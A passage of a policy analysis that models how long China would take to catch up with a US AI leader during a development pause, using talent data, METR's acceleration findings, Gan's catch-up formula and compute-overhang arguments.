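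These limits help China keep its experts, but they also have drawbacks. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reports Bloomberg's suggestion that ambitious engineers may now have to decide early in their careers whether to leave. Chinese researchers in California who are thinking of going home must presumably also consider that they might not be able to leave again.

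### Experience of the largest runs

Training a frontier model takes knowledge that few papers contain, such as how to keep a run going when hundreds of chips fail every week, or which early signs of trouble will go away on their own. People learn this mostly by training models. Li, a researcher at the Singapore institute RSIS, calls it "the tacit layer" and says this is the knowledge that stops moving when fewer people cross borders, according to ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026).

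China's largest known site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, so probably nobody at a Chinese company has managed a training run on 400,000, the size assumed earlier for a current frontier model. But Chinese engineers have trained models with trillions of parameters, so they would be extending what they know. If a three-month run failed twice, each time after a month, China would lose two months. Inexperience could plausibly add a few months to the catch-up time, but it is unlikely to add years.

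### Why more researchers do not replace chips

Because researchers need chips to test their ideas, extra people are of limited use without extra chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Software progress here means gains in algorithmic efficiency.

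In this model, a country with a tenth of the leader's research compute and the same number of researchers progresses at about 35% of the leader's speed. It would need six to seven times as many researchers to keep up. China leads the NeurIPS count by 37 to 32, and those 16% more researchers would make it only 8% faster than it would be with equal numbers.

The AI Futures Project reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a more extreme case. It imagined AI multiplying the number of researchers by 1,000, each as good as the best humans, and estimated that progress would speed up only 25-fold because experiments would still need chips. It concluded that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would make very little difference. That is a bit too dismissive, because if the same relationship held for smaller increases, four times as many researchers would make progress almost twice as fast.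 But China is nowhere near having four times as many. The project also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff.

The exponents are assumed, not measured. The formula probably overstates how much a country gains by continuing to add researchers, because at some point most of them would be waiting for chips. A shortage of researchers is therefore unlikely to limit China's speed, and hiring more would do little to raise it.

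### What a pause does to the leader's staff

If a rule left no compute for training or experiments, many researchers at the leading American companies would lose the most interesting part of their jobs. Some would move to safety research, which needs similar skills. IFP suggests that a slowdown could direct talent there, or into new applications and wider use of existing models. Others would go to banks, drug companies or universities, or retire on what they have earned.

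Losses like these would slow the leader's restart only moderately. In Greenblatt's model, a company that lost a fifth of its researchers and kept all its chips would make progress 12% more slowly when it resumed. The slowdown would be larger if the lost researchers included most of the people who knew how to run large training jobs.

Staff who moved to the holdout would add to its talent and reduce the leader's. Those most likely to move are the 35% of American-based NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China, who make up about 11% of all NeurIPS authors. The table shows only how headcounts would change if some of them went to China during a pause.

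| Share of the pool that moves | Increase in China's researchers | Increase in the speed of its software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as many as left in six years | 3% | 2% |
| 50% | 15% | 8% |
| 100% | 30% | 16% |

Even an exodus of researchers would therefore add little through numbers alone, but a small team with the right knowledge could matter far more. If a dozen people from one American company brought methods that halved the compute needed to train a model, they would save China the four to eight months that such an improvement normally takes. Their knowledge would be most valuable in the first months of a pause. It would then go out of date, but more slowly than it does now, because the leader would not be replacing its methods.

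Researchers are unlikely to move to China in large numbers. Companies that can still sell their existing models can afford to keep paying their researchers, and a pause with a known end gives people a reason to wait. Many of the researchers born in China have lived in the United States for a decade or more, and Beijing's travel rules make returning a bigger commitment.

The leader could also drive researchers away. The AI Futures Project warns that many would quit if the government isolated them on a military base without phones. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government. A pausing government that treated its Chinese-born researchers as suspects might push out people it was trying to keep.

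### How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that AI can replace some research labour. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, but this conclusion covers only well-specified tasks.

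The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

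METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

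Outsiders cannot check the 80% because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. The evidence from public models was also less clear for most of the year. IFP says that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as late as August, and Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is hard to deny only when one includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) infers this speedup from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. Better software is only one source of progress, so software must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers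 use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate of the present uplift to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

Tadepalli thinks AI accounts for less of the acceleration. A company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would want to give them more chips for experiments, and those extra chips would explain part of the acceleration. On that assumption, AI's own share falls below 50%. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because chips used for experiments are a separate category. However, Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, so the estimate is plausible but not measured.

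The dispute matters a great deal for a country outside the pause. China could copy a speed-up that came from better models once its own were as good, but not one that came from more chips.

### Why the level at which the leader stops matters

China's research could speed up sharply once its own models can do much of the work. If the leader pauses below that level, China has to catch up with mostly human researchers, but if the leader pauses well above it, China gets automated help for the last part of the catch-up.

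The example below assumes that China starts 15 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index and gains 1.25 points a month, so it would normally take 12 months to catch up. It leaves out the gradual loss of American help. Above a certain level of capability, AI raises China's speed by either 25% or 100%. The higher figure is about what METR found at Anthropic.

| Part of the gap that lies above that level | Speed rises by 25% | Speed doubles |
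|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12 months |
| The last 5 points | 11 months | 10 months |
| All 15 points | 10 months | 6 months |

Nobody knows how capable AI must be to replace research talent, and there may be no sharp threshold. The writer Benjamin Todd expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, according to an extrapolation Mowshowitz cites. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, while a simple METR forecast has AI doing over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If the earlier dates are right, delaying a pause by even six months could freeze the frontier at a level that helps a follower much more.

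Part of the effect may already be unavoidable. Anthropic's acceleration began around October 2025, and the best Chinese models are probably now as good as public American models from the spring of 2026. If model quality were all that mattered, Chinese laboratories should already be speeding up. Instead, the gap widened during the autumn. Chip shortages are one explanation, but the early part of Anthropic's acceleration also had other causes, and a few months of releases are too little evidence to support a conclusion.

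### Automated researchers need chips too

AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to carry out their experiments. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do. A Chinese laboratory with an equally good model but far fewer chips would get less research out of it.

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of the difference. Suppose the leader has five units of AI work for every unit of human work, which raises its research labour sixfold. Its software progress would then be 2.7 times as fast. If the holdout could run only a tenth as much AI per human researcher, it would have half a unit of AI work for every unit of human work, and its software progress would be only 25% faster. If AI researchers needed so few chips that the holdout could run as many as it wanted, it would get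 the full 2.7-fold increase, but from a lower starting speed because it would still have fewer chips for experiments.

The true figure is probably somewhere in between. It could be closer to the higher one if AI chooses experiments better than people do, because each chip would then produce more progress. IFP describes an AI safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar amount of time. One project with two people is weak evidence, but a laboratory short of chips would particularly benefit from choosing its experiments better.

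China could also use American AI models to do research. While those models remain on sale, a Chinese laboratory that gets around the access rules can have Claude write its code and plan its experiments, and Claude would run in American data centres. The United States could refuse such customers, but someone debugging a training run looks much like any other programmer, so enforcement would be imperfect. The experiments would still have to run on China's own chips.

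## Calculating the time needed to catch a halted leader

A holdout's catch-up time depends on its lag, the speed of its own research, and how quickly help from the leader runs out. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combined these factors in a formula in November 2026. The simplest version uses two numbers, the lag in months and the share of the holdout's progress that is borrowed from the leader.

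### Deriving the formula

In Gan's model, the holdout's monthly progress has two parts:

speed = a + dG.

Here a is what the holdout's own research adds each month, G is the capability gap, and d is the fraction of the gap that the holdout closes each month by learning from the leader. If the holdout is 14 points behind and d is 1/14, or about 7%, learning from the leader adds one point a month. That falls to half a point when the gap has halved, and to zero when the gap has closed.

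A follower gains less from borrowing as it catches up. While its model is far behind, it can learn something from almost every answer the leader's model gives, but once it is nearly level, it would give most of those answers itself.

While both sides advance at the same speed, the lag is the gap divided by that speed:

L = G ÷ (a + dG).

When the leader halts, the gap shrinks by a + dG a month. It is easier to track the quantity G + a/d, because d times this quantity is dG + a, which is exactly how fast it shrinks. It therefore decays at a constant rate d, like a radioactive sample. If the gap was G₀ at the halt, then after t months

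G + a/d = (G₀ + a/d) × e^(−dt).

The holdout catches up when G reaches zero, which happens when the right-hand side has fallen to a/d. Solving for the time gives

T = ln(1 + u) ÷ d, where u = dG₀ ÷ a.

The number u is the ratio of borrowed progress to own research on the day of the halt. Dividing T by the lag removes the points and leaves

T ÷ L = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u.

It is often easier to think in terms of the borrowed share b, which equals u ÷ (1 + u). The same result is then

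T = L × −ln(1 − b) ÷ b.

If the holdout borrows nothing, T equals L. As the borrowed share grows, the ratio of T to L rises slowly at first, then steeply as the share approaches 100%.

### A seven-month lag

The table shows how much of the gap is left after the leader halts, again for a holdout that is 14 points and seven months behind.

| Months after the halt | Nothing borrowed | 50% borrowed | 80% borrowed |
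|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 points | 14 points | 14 points |
| 3 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Catch-up time** | **7 months** | **9.7 months** | **14.1 months** |

The three holdouts are within a point of each other after three months. Someone who measured the gap this early in a pause would learn little about the borrowed share, and could easily conclude that a holdout was about to overtake the leader. Most of the extra time comes at the end, when the holdout with 80% borrowed needs about five months to close the last 2.8 points.

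### Where the 12 months come from

Gan's fuller version adds growing compute and research that speeds up as models improve. Its follower starts six months behind and catches up in 12 months, a figure Gan took from the AI Futures Project as an input. Gan adjusted the follower's own research and its rate of borrowing until the model reproduced that figure. With those settings, the follower borrows 81% of its initial progress, but neither that share nor the 12 months was measured.

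The one-year estimate is the project's judgement. Its August 2026 post starts from an American lead of four to eight months and points to China's borrowing, but shows no calculation that gets from these to a year. Its writers had spent less than a week on their proposals and said none was polished. They are experienced forecasters, so their judgement deserves some weight, but Gan's result doesn't add to that weight.

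Gan's formula is still useful for checking whether the judgement fits the other evidence. For catch-up to take 12 months, the borrowed share would have to be 94% with a lag of four months, 80% with six, about 70% with seven and 58% with eight.

These shares are higher than the earlier middle estimate of 40%, which came from the same 12 months but assumed that American help would stop at once. If that help instead fades as Gan assumes, a 40% share and a seven-month lag give a catch-up time of only nine months. The evidence that doesn't depend on the project's judgement, such as Z.ai's delayed model and the original research in Kimi K3, suggests a share of 20% to 60%, which gives a catch-up time of about eight to 11 months.

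The calibration also implies that the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed at the same level of capability. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the follower would need just 1.7% of the leader's compute to reach that speed. China has far more than that. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that it had a fifth as many chips as the United States, and newer estimates put the figure at a seventh to a tenth. The mismatch remains if we compare companies, since the same essay estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced chips and OpenAI had 5% to 10%.

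With a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower's own research would run at 32% of the leader's speed. Gan's results for followers with more compute imply that this follower would catch up in eight to nine months, starting from the same six-month lag. If Chinese chips do only half as much useful work, catching up would take about ten months. The 81% figure is probably too high unless China gets much less research out of its chips than even the ten-month estimate assumes.

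### What lengthens the catch-up time most

Gan tested how policies that slow the follower change the catch-up time. Cutting the follower's own research by a quarter raises it from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3, and halving the rate at which it borrows raises it to 14.9.

Gan's figure of 4.4 months for a follower with as much compute as the leader assumes that the follower borrows nothing from the leader. The follower makes the same progress faster than the leader did because compute has grown in the six months since.

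tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to fix. Gan's formula gives a more qualified answer, because the benefit depends on how much the holdout borrows in the first place. The table uses a seven-month lag.

| Borrowed share | No change | Own research halved | Borrowing halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.8 months | 14.2 months | 8.2 months |
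| 40% | 8.9 months | 14.8 months | 10.1 months |
| 60% | 10.7 months | 16.2 months | 13.1 months |
| 80% | 14.1 months | 19.2 months | 19.2 months |

The two policies are equally effective only if the holdout borrows 80%. At 40%, halving its own research adds almost six months, while halving its borrowing adds about one. Stopping distillation may still be worth doing, since American companies can do much of that work themselves, but it would add many months only if the borrowed share is high. Under Gan's square-root rule, halving the holdout's own research would mean taking away three quarters of its research compute, which would also be hard to achieve with export controls.

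### Testing the assumptions

Gan assumed for simplicity that borrowing falls in proportion to the gap, and no data support this rule over the alternatives. Borrowing might instead continue at full strength until the holdout catches up, if the leader's best model stays on sale and remains just as easy to copy. Or it might end immediately, if the leader withdraws its models and stops publishing. The table compares the three rules for a seven-month lag.

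| Borrowed share | Full strength until level | Fades with the gap | Ends at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 months | 7.8 months | 8.8 months |
| 40% | 7 months | 8.9 months | 11.7 months |
| 60% | 7 months | 10.7 months | 17.5 months |
| 80% | 7 months | 14.1 months | 35 months |

The choice of rule hardly matters when the share is 20%, but it matters more than anything else in the calculation when the share is 80%. This is another reason to be careful with Gan's calibration.

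**The model assumes no backlog of unused knowledge.** Borrowing depends only on the current gap, but a Chinese laboratory could have papers it has not yet tried to reproduce and millions of stored answers from American models. If this backlog kept borrowing at full strength for three months after the halt, and borrowing then followed Gan's rule, the catch-up time would fall by only 0.3 months if the share is 40% and 0.7 months if it is 80%, because borrowing would have been strong in those months anyway. A backlog would matter more if the leader had cut off access on the day of the halt.

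The simple formula assumes that speeds stay constant, so it ignores growing compute and help from better AI, both of which the fuller version includes. The results are still close. With a six-month lag and borrowed shares of 41%, 61% and 81%, the simple formula gives catch-up times of 7.7, 9.3 and 12.3 months, and the fuller version gives 7.6, 9.1 and 12.0. This is largely because the follower in the fuller version speeds up about as much as the leader did when making the same progress.

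China might speed up less than in Gan's calculation. Gan assumes that both sides' compute doubles every six months, but China's factories would add only about 28% to its stock in the first year of a pause. The fuller version of the calculation also starts at a later stage than today's, when AI can automate machine learning engineering. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a similar milestone, fully automated coding, between 2027 and 2030. If the leader stopped before AI reached that stage, China would get less help from its own models while catching up.

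**The chip supply doesn't change suddenly.** A pause could easily come with a change in either direction. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to at least double if it loses its rented chips abroad, according to The Business Times. If all of China slowed to half speed, both in its own research and in learning from American models, every catch-up time in the model would double. With a seven-month lag and a 40% share, catching up would take about 18 months. But Moonshot depends unusually heavily on foreign chips, so this is probably too pessimistic for China as a whole.

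China could also put its chips into one project. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project expected China to do this with two thirds of its AI compute, even without a pause. If the best Chinese company now has a tenth of the country's chips and a national project had half, the project would have five times the company's research compute, and by Gan's rule its own research would be 2.2 times as fast. The catch-up time would be about four and a half months, plus the time needed to set up the project. The true gain would be smaller, because Chinese laboratories already share some of their research through papers. This is still the most worrying case for a leader, and neither the present lag nor the AI Futures Project's judgement accounts for it.

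The calculation measures all abilities on one scale, but China's lag differs from field to field. Because the catch-up time T is proportional to the lag, with a borrowed share of 40% a four-month lag takes about five months to close and a ten-month lag takes nearly 13. A government worried about one ability should use the lag in that ability. The borrowed share may also differ, because the leading companies' safeguards make it harder to copy their models' skill at cyberattacks than their skill at office work.

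The calculation assumes that the leader's best model is public. But Gan measures the gap to the true frontier, which can include unreleased models that the holdout can't distil. If the best unreleased model is two months ahead of the best public one, the holdout in the 14-point example with a 40% share would catch up with the public model after 8.9 months. Its own research would then have to cover the other four points at 1.2 points a month, which would take another 3.3 months, for a total of just over a year. The AI Futures Project's figure of 12 months may therefore be about right, though for a reason it did not give.

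### Estimates by other routes

scaling01's trend-line forecast, in which China matches Claude Mythos Preview 11 months after its announcement, has a 90% band of 8.7 to 14.4 months. The trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies gave less, 8.6 months for Moonshot and 8.8 for Z.ai. These forecasts aim at a fixed level, as a holdout would in a pause, but they assume that American models keep improving and that China keeps learning from them. A real pause should therefore take longer. Both company forecasts fall in the last days of December 2026, and they look optimistic now that both companies expect their next large models to be late.

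Calculating when China could repeat the leader's training run is the only method that uses neither the lag nor anyone's view of the catch-up time. The result depends heavily on how fast the compute requirement falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that the requirement halves every six to eight months. At that rate, a developer that starts with a tenth of the necessary compute and increases it by 28% a year would need 20 to 24 months, including training.

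Scher's central estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls twentyfold each year, which implies a catch-up time of about 12 months, including training. The 80% interval, twofold to 200-fold, implies between eight and 32 months. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such figures could change them by nearly a factor of ten. This method is therefore a weak check, although it makes a catch-up time of two or three months hard to believe for any developer that starts with a tenth of the compute it needs.

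| Route | Catch-up time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Present lag | 6 to 9 months | Ignores borrowing and chips |
| scaling01's trend lines | 9 to 11 months | American help continues |
| Gan's formula, 20% to 60% borrowed, public frontier | 8 to 11 months | Leaves out unreleased models |
| The same, with two months of unreleased progress | 10 to 16 months | Assumes nothing leaks |
| AI Futures Project | About 12 months | A judgement without a published calculation |
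| Affordability, threefold shortage | 9 to 13 months | Leaves out the experiments before the run |
| Affordability, tenfold shortage | 15 to 24 months | Fits one company better than a country |

The agreement on about a year is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Those based on the present lag, the trend lines and Gan's formula all use much the same benchmark scores, and the AI Futures Project presumably considered them too. Its one-year estimate also assumed a lead of about six months, from before the American releases of autumn 2026. If its reasoning still held and the catch-up time were twice the lag, the current lag of seven or eight months would give a catch-up time of 14 to 16 months.

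China would need about a year to reach the true frontier, as a reasonable central estimate, if its chip supply neither collapses nor goes into a single project. It would probably reach the public frontier two or three months sooner.

### Running the calculation

The following procedure extends Gan's formula to cover changes in research speed, unreleased models and delays. It needs a calculator with a natural logarithm key.

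1. Choose the lag behind the best public model, L, in months.
2. Choose the borrowed share, b, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
3. Choose r, the speed of the holdout's own research during the pause compared with now. Fewer chips make it less than 1. A national project or better AI makes it more than 1. On Gan's rule, r is the square root of the change in research compute.
4. Choose q, the strength of borrowing compared with now. If the leader's safeguards stop half of it, q is 0.5.
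5. Choose U, the number of months by which the leader's unreleased models are ahead of its public ones. Subtract any such lead that the holdout has.
6. Choose D, the months lost to failed training runs or to moving chips.
7. Calculate

T = (L ÷ bq) × ln(1 + bq ÷ ((1 − b) × r)) + U ÷ ((1 − b) × r) + D.

If b or q is zero, the formula divides by zero, so T = (L + U) ÷ ((1 − b) × r) + D applies instead.

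The table gives three examples. The fast case allows two months to set up a national project, and the slow case allows two months for failed runs.

| Input | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag, L | 6 months | 7.5 months | 9 months |
| Borrowed share, b | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Own research, r | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Borrowing, q | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unreleased lead, U | 1 month | 2 months | 2 months |
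| Delays, D | 2 months | 0 | 2 months |
| **Catch-up time, T** | **7 months** | **13 months** | **25 months** |

The fast and slow cases are unlikely because each requires every input to favour the same outcome. Changing one input at a time from the middle case shows which inputs affect the catch-up time most. A lag of six or nine months gives a catch-up time of 11 or 15 months, a borrowed share of 0.2 or 0.6 gives 11 or 16.5 months, and an r of 1.5 or 0.75 gives 9 or 16 months. When time is limited, the borrowed share and the future of China's chips therefore deserve the most attention.

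## What remains of the lead after pauses of different lengths

The leader keeps part of its lead if the pause is shorter than the catch-up time, which is 13 months in the middle case. A longer pause puts the holdout ahead. The lead can also grow back after the restart, at a rate that depends on how much the holdout was borrowing and how many chips the leader added during the pause.

### The lead on the last day of a pause

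If the holdout trails by L months and borrows a share b of its progress, then after t months the fraction of the gap that remains is

(e^(−bt/L) − (1 − b)) ÷ b,

or 1 − t/L if it borrows nothing. With a seven-month lag, a six-month pause leaves 14% of the gap if the holdout borrows nothing, 30% if it borrows half and 38% if it borrows 80%.

The table uses the fast, middle and slow cases from the catch-up calculation, including the leader's unreleased models. It gives the lead in months of progress at the leader's pre-pause speed. It assumes that delays come at the start and that once a holdout passes the frozen frontier, it continues at the constant speed of its own research.

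| Length of pause | Low (fast holdout) | Middle | High (slow holdout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 9.5 months | 11 months |
| 3 months | 5.6 (80%) | 6.7 (71%) | 10.1 (92%) |
| 6 months | 1.8 (25%) | 4.4 (46%) | 7.8 (71%) |
| 12 months | Holdout 5.5 ahead | 0.5 (6%) | 4.4 (40%) |
| 24 months | Holdout 20 ahead | Holdout 7 ahead | 0.3 (3%) |
| 36 months | Holdout 34 ahead | Holdout 14 ahead | Holdout 3 ahead |

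A three-month pause uses up little of the lead in every case. The fast holdout has gained less by then than the middle one only because it spends its first two months setting up a national project. After six months, the leader could have anywhere from a quarter to almost three quarters of its lead left, depending on the case. To keep half of the lead, a government would have to end the pause after about five months with a fast holdout, five and a half with a middle one and ten with a slow one.

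The last two rows are much less reliable than the others because a country's research is unlikely to run at a constant speed for three years. They still show that a pause of two years or more uses up the whole lead in models unless nearly every input favours the leader.

### What happens after the restart

If the leader restarts at a steady speed v, Gan shows that the gap moves toward a resting level of

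(v − a) ÷ d.

where a is again the holdout's own research and d its rate of borrowing. At that distance, the two together exactly match the leader's speed. If the holdout was keeping pace before the pause and the leader returns to its old speed, the resting level is the old gap. A holdout that has come close to the leader has less left to copy, so it slows down and drops back.

A holdout that borrows nothing has no such resting level. It moves at the leader's speed whatever the gap between them, so it keeps everything it gained. The table shows the 14-point, seven-month example through a six-month pause.

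| | Nothing borrowed | 50% borrowed | 80% borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | 14 points | 14 points | 14 points |
| At the restart | 2.0 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| 12 months later | 2.0 | 9.9 | 11.8 |
| 24 months later | 2.0 | 12.2 | 13.4 |

The contrast is sharper if the holdout has overtaken the leader. After a 12-month pause, a holdout that borrowed half of its progress is 2.3 points ahead. It now gains one point a month while the leader gains two, so the leader passes it again in a little over two months. A holdout that borrowed nothing is ten points ahead, and the leader never catches it because both now progress at the same speed.

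The lead recovers slowly enough to matter if the leader might need to pause again. If half of the holdout's progress is borrowed, it takes about ten months to lose half of what it gained during the pause. If a second pause began a year after the first ended, the holdout would catch up after 7.5 months, compared with 9.7 months the first time.

### Chips that build up during the pause

These examples assume that the leader returns to its old rate of progress after the pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a laboratory that resumes larger training runs after a pause will progress at its old rate or catch up to where it would have been without the pause. In this debate, an overhang is the room to increase capabilities quickly once the rules allow it, mainly by using more training compute.

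*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the stretch from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. In this model, a leader that pauses makes up part of the lost time because compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A 12-month pause at the start of the stretch delays its end by only 5.2 months. The same formula gives the values for other pause lengths.

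| Pause at the start | Delay at the end |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 months |
| 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 21.6 months |

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes the claim that an overhang makes a pause harmful on balance from the claim that it makes a pause less helpful than it looks, which people often confuse. The table supports the second claim. The overhang also helps a leader worried about a rival, because the holdout gains no ground from whatever time the leader makes up.

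The build-up also explains why the original leader still finishes first after a 36-month pause, at month 39.6, although the follower overtakes it during the pause. The leader's compute grows 64-fold over those three years, so by Gan's square-root rule its research resumes at eight times its earlier speed. It then does 18 months of work in 3.6 months.

The follower's compute grows just as fast, but in Gan's calibration its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. It had been keeping up mainly by borrowing from the leader, which it can't do once it is ahead. Under Gan's equations, it would be about a fifth of the way along the capability scale when the leader restarted. The leader would pass it about two months later, and the follower's own research would not reach the end of the scale until about month 48.

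That 13% is probably too low for China. The figure for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 32%. At that figure, and with compute still doubling every six months, the follower would reach the end at about month 35, before the leader had restarted. So Gan's result can reverse with a more realistic figure for China's present chips.

The growth assumption is unrealistic in the other direction. In the middle projection, China's factories would roughly triple its stock in three years, far short of the assumed 64-fold increase. A follower that started with a tenth of the leader's compute and grew only that fast would have done little more than a third of the necessary research by month 36, and still less than half in the high projection for Chinese chips. The leader's comeback is therefore plausible if controls hold, but doubtful if China can import or rent chips freely.

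Gan's model also leaves out that a leader could learn from a holdout that had overtaken it, as American companies already learn from Chinese papers. But regaining the lead would help little if the holdout had already used its temporary lead to do serious damage.

### If the chips do not build up

Gan assumes that compute grows by itself but acknowledges that restraint could change how much companies invest. If the leader's research compute stayed flat during the 36-month pause and grew again only afterwards, the leader would need the full 18 months and finish at month 54, six months after the follower in Gan's original calibration. To finish first, the leader would have to increase its research compute to a little more than three times its initial level during the pause. The world's AI compute has recently grown by about that much in a single year, so the leader has a wide margin unless investment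 collapses.

A collapse would be hard to reverse quickly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Crusoe planned to expand its data centre campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began, and Meta's larger Hyperion site has a lead time of four to five years. In a six-month pause, most projects would already be under construction, and companies would probably finish them. In a three-year pause, companies could cancel projects in the first year and then lack that computing capacity when the pause ended.

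The leader could partly make up for cancelled projects by taking chips from other uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Frontier companies could rent or buy some of the rest, but only if they could afford to outbid its current users.

Even moderate losses of compute and staff greatly reduce the lead that the leader eventually regains. In Greenblatt's formula for software progress, a company that lost half of its research compute and a fifth of its researchers would work at 65% of its old speed. If its overall progress slowed as much, the leader in the 14-point example would restart at 1.3 points a month instead of two. A holdout that had borrowed half of its progress would make one point a month by itself. The lead recovers in proportion to the difference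 between the two speeds, so a 35% loss of speed would cut it by 70%, from 14 points to 4.2.

Past technologies provide little evidence that development catches up quickly after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for technologies that returned to their earlier trend after a pause and found none. The closest cases were land speed records, where the catch-up was partial and did not last, and possibly the US Navy between the world wars. After the naval treaties lapsed in 1936, the United States built aircraft carriers at an extraordinary rate, which one commenter offered as an example of overhang. Another commenter replied that the war caused the growth.

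This is a reason to doubt that leaders automatically return to trend, but only weak evidence about AI. An overhang can form only if an important input keeps accumulating while development is stopped. That would happen in AI if companies kept buying chips to serve their customers, but it is unclear how many of the historical cases had a similar buildup.

### Why a later start gives the leader less time

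Growing compute also helps a holdout that breaks an agreement after both sides have paused. In Gan's model, the catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a one-year mutual pause and to 5.7 after a two-year one. The capability gap is the same in each case, but after one year the holdout has four times the compute and does its own research twice as fast.

Extra chips do not speed up borrowing in this model, which reduces their effect. A follower that borrows nothing and starts with enough chips to keep pace would need 6 months at the beginning, 3.3 months after a year and 1.7 months after two.

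China's catch-up time would shrink more slowly if it depended on its own factories. The 28% growth projected for the first year would raise its research speed by only 13%. With the other inputs from Gan's calibration, the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about 11.5 after a year and 10.5 after two. A mutual pause that lets both sides import chips freely would therefore shorten the catch-up time faster than one that keeps the controls in place.

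The leader's advantage at a restart could be dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused during an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which chips would be destroyed if the deal collapsed. This would also remove much of the chip stockpile the leader would use to regain its lead.

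### How far the leader can slow down

A leader that slows down without stopping keeps its lead as long as it progresses at least as fast as the holdout does through its own research. In the 14-point example with half of the progress borrowed, that threshold is one point a month, half the leader's old speed.

| Leader's speed, points a month | What happens to the 14-point gap |
|---|---|
| 2 | Stays at 14 points |
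| 1.5 | Shrinks toward 7 points |
| 1 | Shrinks toward zero but never closes |
| 0.5 | Closes after 15 months |
| 0 | Closes after 10 months |

If the holdout borrowed nothing, any slowdown would eventually cause the leader to fall behind. At 1.5 points a month, the leader would lose its lead after 28 months.

A leader can stay ahead after a pause but have much less time for a later one. Once the gap in the example has shrunk to seven points, the holdout would catch up after 5.7 months of a complete halt, compared with 9.7 months at the start.

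Gan calculates that the leader must devote at least 0.86% of its compute to capability research to keep its lead indefinitely, compared with 50% at full speed. The minimum is this low because the leader can match the follower's own research with about 1.7% of the research compute it uses at full speed. If the leader devotes only 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

The figure is so low because of the same doubtful calibration. The leader must put as much effective compute into research as the holdout does. If both normally use half of their compute for research and China has a tenth as much compute as the leader, the minimum is 5% of the leader's compute. If China has a seventh as much, the minimum is 7%. Both figures halve if Chinese chips do only half as much useful work.

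This puts the AI Futures Project's proposal close to the limit, because it leaves only 5% of compute for capability research after reserving the rest for customers and safety research. The project's forecasters assume the safety research would also advance capabilities, by as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research would. On that assumption, the leader would probably stay ahead, but a Chinese national project that shared its results could remove the margin.

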